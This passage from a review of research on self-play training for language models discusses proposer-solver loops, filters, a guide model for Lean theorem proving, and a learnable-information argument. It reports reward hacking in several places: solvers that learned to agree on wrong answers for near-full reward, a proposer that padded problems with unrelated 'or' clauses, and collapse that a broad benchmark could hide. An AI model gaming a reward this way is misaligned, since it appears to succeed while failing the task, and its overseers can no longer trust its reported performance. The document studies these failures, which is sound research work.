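| Filter | Solver's reward | Proposer's reference | Python | Toy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Grounded | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
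| On | Self-consistency | True output | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Self-consistency | Claimed output | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Grounded | Claimed output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Self-consistency | True output | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Self-consistency | Claimed output | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, every run with the filter learned, and every run without it collapsed. The unfiltered self-consistency solvers learned to agree on wrong answers, and within about 200 steps they earned nearly the full reward while getting almost everything wrong. The unfiltered grounded solvers failed because the pool filled with programs whose output was ambiguous, for example because it depended on a random ordering. Such programs can't exist in the toy language. There, the grounded solvers stayed near their starting level, and only the self-consistency solvers collapsed.

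Pu and colleagues conclude that controlling what enters the training pool matters more than the reward. Their toy-language results support a narrower conclusion, because a grounded reward prevented collapse there without a filter. On Python, removing the filter also undermined the grounded reward, since a program with no fixed output has no right answer. The experiment shows that checking the tasks can be enough to keep a self-consistency reward stable, at least for one small model on two tasks. Because the filter has to run the programs, it is also an outside check, so the experiment doesn't show that training can work without one.

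Counterintuitively, without the filter, the self-consistency solver collapsed sooner on Python when the proposer's reward used the true output. Pu and colleagues explain that this proposer wrote cleaner programs, on which the solver's answers converged more quickly. Because the solver's reward measured only agreement, faster convergence led to faster collapse. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one pair of runs and fits poorly with their statement elsewhere that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks. In the toy language, the run that used the true output in the proposer's reward ended with the higher accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18.

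The researchers also made the filter admit some programs that should have failed, using self-consistency rewards and claimed outputs. When it admitted 5% of such programs, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy in training grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on new output-prediction problems barely changed. That accuracy was still 0.65 when the filter admitted 20%, but fell to 0.004 at 40%. Even at 40%, the average over several kinds of test was slightly above its starting level, so a broad benchmark could have hidden the collapse.

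The solver eventually stopped improving despite a strict filter on the proposer's tasks. Late in training, fewer than 1% of those tasks qualified for the pool, mostly because their difficulty no longer suited the solver. Reusing old tasks helped the solver improve for a while longer.

### Self-Guided Self-Play

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the supply of problems useful for longer. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, builds on STP, and both STP researchers were on the team. The method adds a third role, a guide that scores the proposer's problems. All three roles start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained to write proofs in Lean.

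The aim is to prove as many as possible of 3,323 fixed Lean problems. For each one still unproved, the proposer writes a simpler, related problem. The solver attempts the originals and the new problems eight times each, and Lean checks the proofs. The proposer's reward is

reward = solve-rate term × guide score

The solve-rate term is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed. It is zero if every attempt fails or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in its batch. The guide score is

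relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Relevance runs from 0 to 5, complexity from 0 to 4, and redundancy is 1 if the problem contains unnecessary assumptions. The whole score is zero if complexity is 3 or 4. Suppose the solver proves a new problem in two of eight attempts, and the guide gives it 4 for relevance, 1 for complexity and 0 for redundancy. The reward is 0.75 × (4 + 1 + 1) = 4.5, which the system then rescales within the batch.

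Without the guide, the proposer learned to write long statements of the form "A or B or C". Such a statement is true if any part of it is true, so adding unrelated parts can make it awkward to prove without making it instructive. Eventually more than 80% of its problems had this form, compared with fewer than 10% of the original problems. The unguided proposer's problems gave the solver more successful proofs to train on than the guided proposer's did, but the solver proved fewer of the original problems.

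Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to each run to estimate how many of the originals it would prove if it continued indefinitely. The estimated ceiling for Self-Guided Self-Play was 7% higher than for their best version of plain reinforcement learning. Comparing the full method with reduced versions suggests where the gain came from:

- Removing only the guide lowered the estimated ceiling from 67.1% to 65.5% of the problems. The estimates can vary by about 1.1% when the researchers drop half the data, so this is a modest difference, though the guided version was ahead throughout training.
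- Removing the guide and also the link to unproved problems eliminated the improvement over plain reinforcement learning. Most of the benefit therefore came from aiming each new problem at a theorem the solver couldn't yet prove.
- A proposer that did not train, with no guide, helped at first, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem it wrote.

The solver's training method mattered too. With a common form of reinforcement learning, the solver became nearly deterministic, so it proved most problems either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning. Training the solver only on successful proofs of problems it solved at most half the time kept its attempts varied enough to avoid this.

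After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the problems than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, which is nearly 100 times as large, did with four attempts per problem. This doesn't make the smaller model a better prover in general, because it had trained on these problems and made more than six million attempts in all, and its total includes every problem it proved at any point.

The guide also depends on human judgement. During a long test run, the researchers read the proposer's problems, looked for flaws and rewrote the guide's instructions to penalize them. The final instructions penalize unrelated "or" clauses, for example. Because the guide doesn't learn during training, a new kind of flaw might require another round of human inspection.

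### The learnable-information argument

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, offer a general explanation for these plateaus. They divide the shortest description of a set of data into two parts:

total length = length of the model + length of what the model can't predict

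The first part, called learnable information, measures the patterns a learner can reuse. A string of zeros has little of either part, while a string of random digits has a lot of the second and almost none of the first. Useful training data has patterns the learner has not yet mastered but can find.

Computation can turn information a system already has into a form it can use, as AlphaZero did with the rules of chess, which helps answer the objection that a closed loop can't create information. Liu, Qi and colleagues argue that a loop will still run out of learnable information unless improvements in the solver carry over to the proposer and verifier, the model's capacity grows, and the system looks for outside information that suits its current ability. They did not build a system that combines all three.

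The researchers reran Absolute Zero with a 3-billion-parameter model. On tasks that required writing a program from examples, the solver's reward rose over nine rounds, while the estimate of learnable information swung between about 76,000 and 474,000 bits. They take this as evidence that rising rewards can hide unstable progress. But the estimates jump between two clusters, one near 76,000 bits and one near 460,000. This may be an artefact of the calculation, which uses whichever pass through the data gives the shortest total description. The researchers also caution that the measure is new and that learnable patterns do not necessarily help with a task.

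### Whether these loops are games

In their slides for *Position* (2026), Liu, Qi and colleagues call training with a proposer and solver "Not Real Self-Play". They argue that it is not zero-sum, has no Nash equilibrium and is closer to automatic curriculum learning, in which a system chooses exercises to suit the learner.

Most of these systems are not zero-sum. R-Zero's proposer, for example, gets the most reward when the solver's answers are split, not when the solver fails, so one side's gain is not the other's loss. But a zero-sum reward alone would not fix these systems. The first version of Language Self-Play used one, and its solver still learned to answer most prompts in Python code.

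The claim about equilibrium is too strong, because every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one Nash equilibrium, whether or not it is zero-sum. But an equilibrium may be worthless. For example, a solver that gives the same answer to every question earns the full self-consistency reward, so it can't gain by changing. In chess or Go, by contrast, no opponent can exploit an equilibrium strategy.

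Most proposer-solver systems are better described as curriculum learning than as self-play, although AlphaZero also learned from a curriculum, since its opponent improved as it did. The more important difference is that the rules of chess restrict both sides to legal moves and determine who won, so winning was well defined even when AlphaZero played badly against itself. In a proposer-solver system, a language model can write a question that has no answer and still be rewarded when its attempts agree on one.
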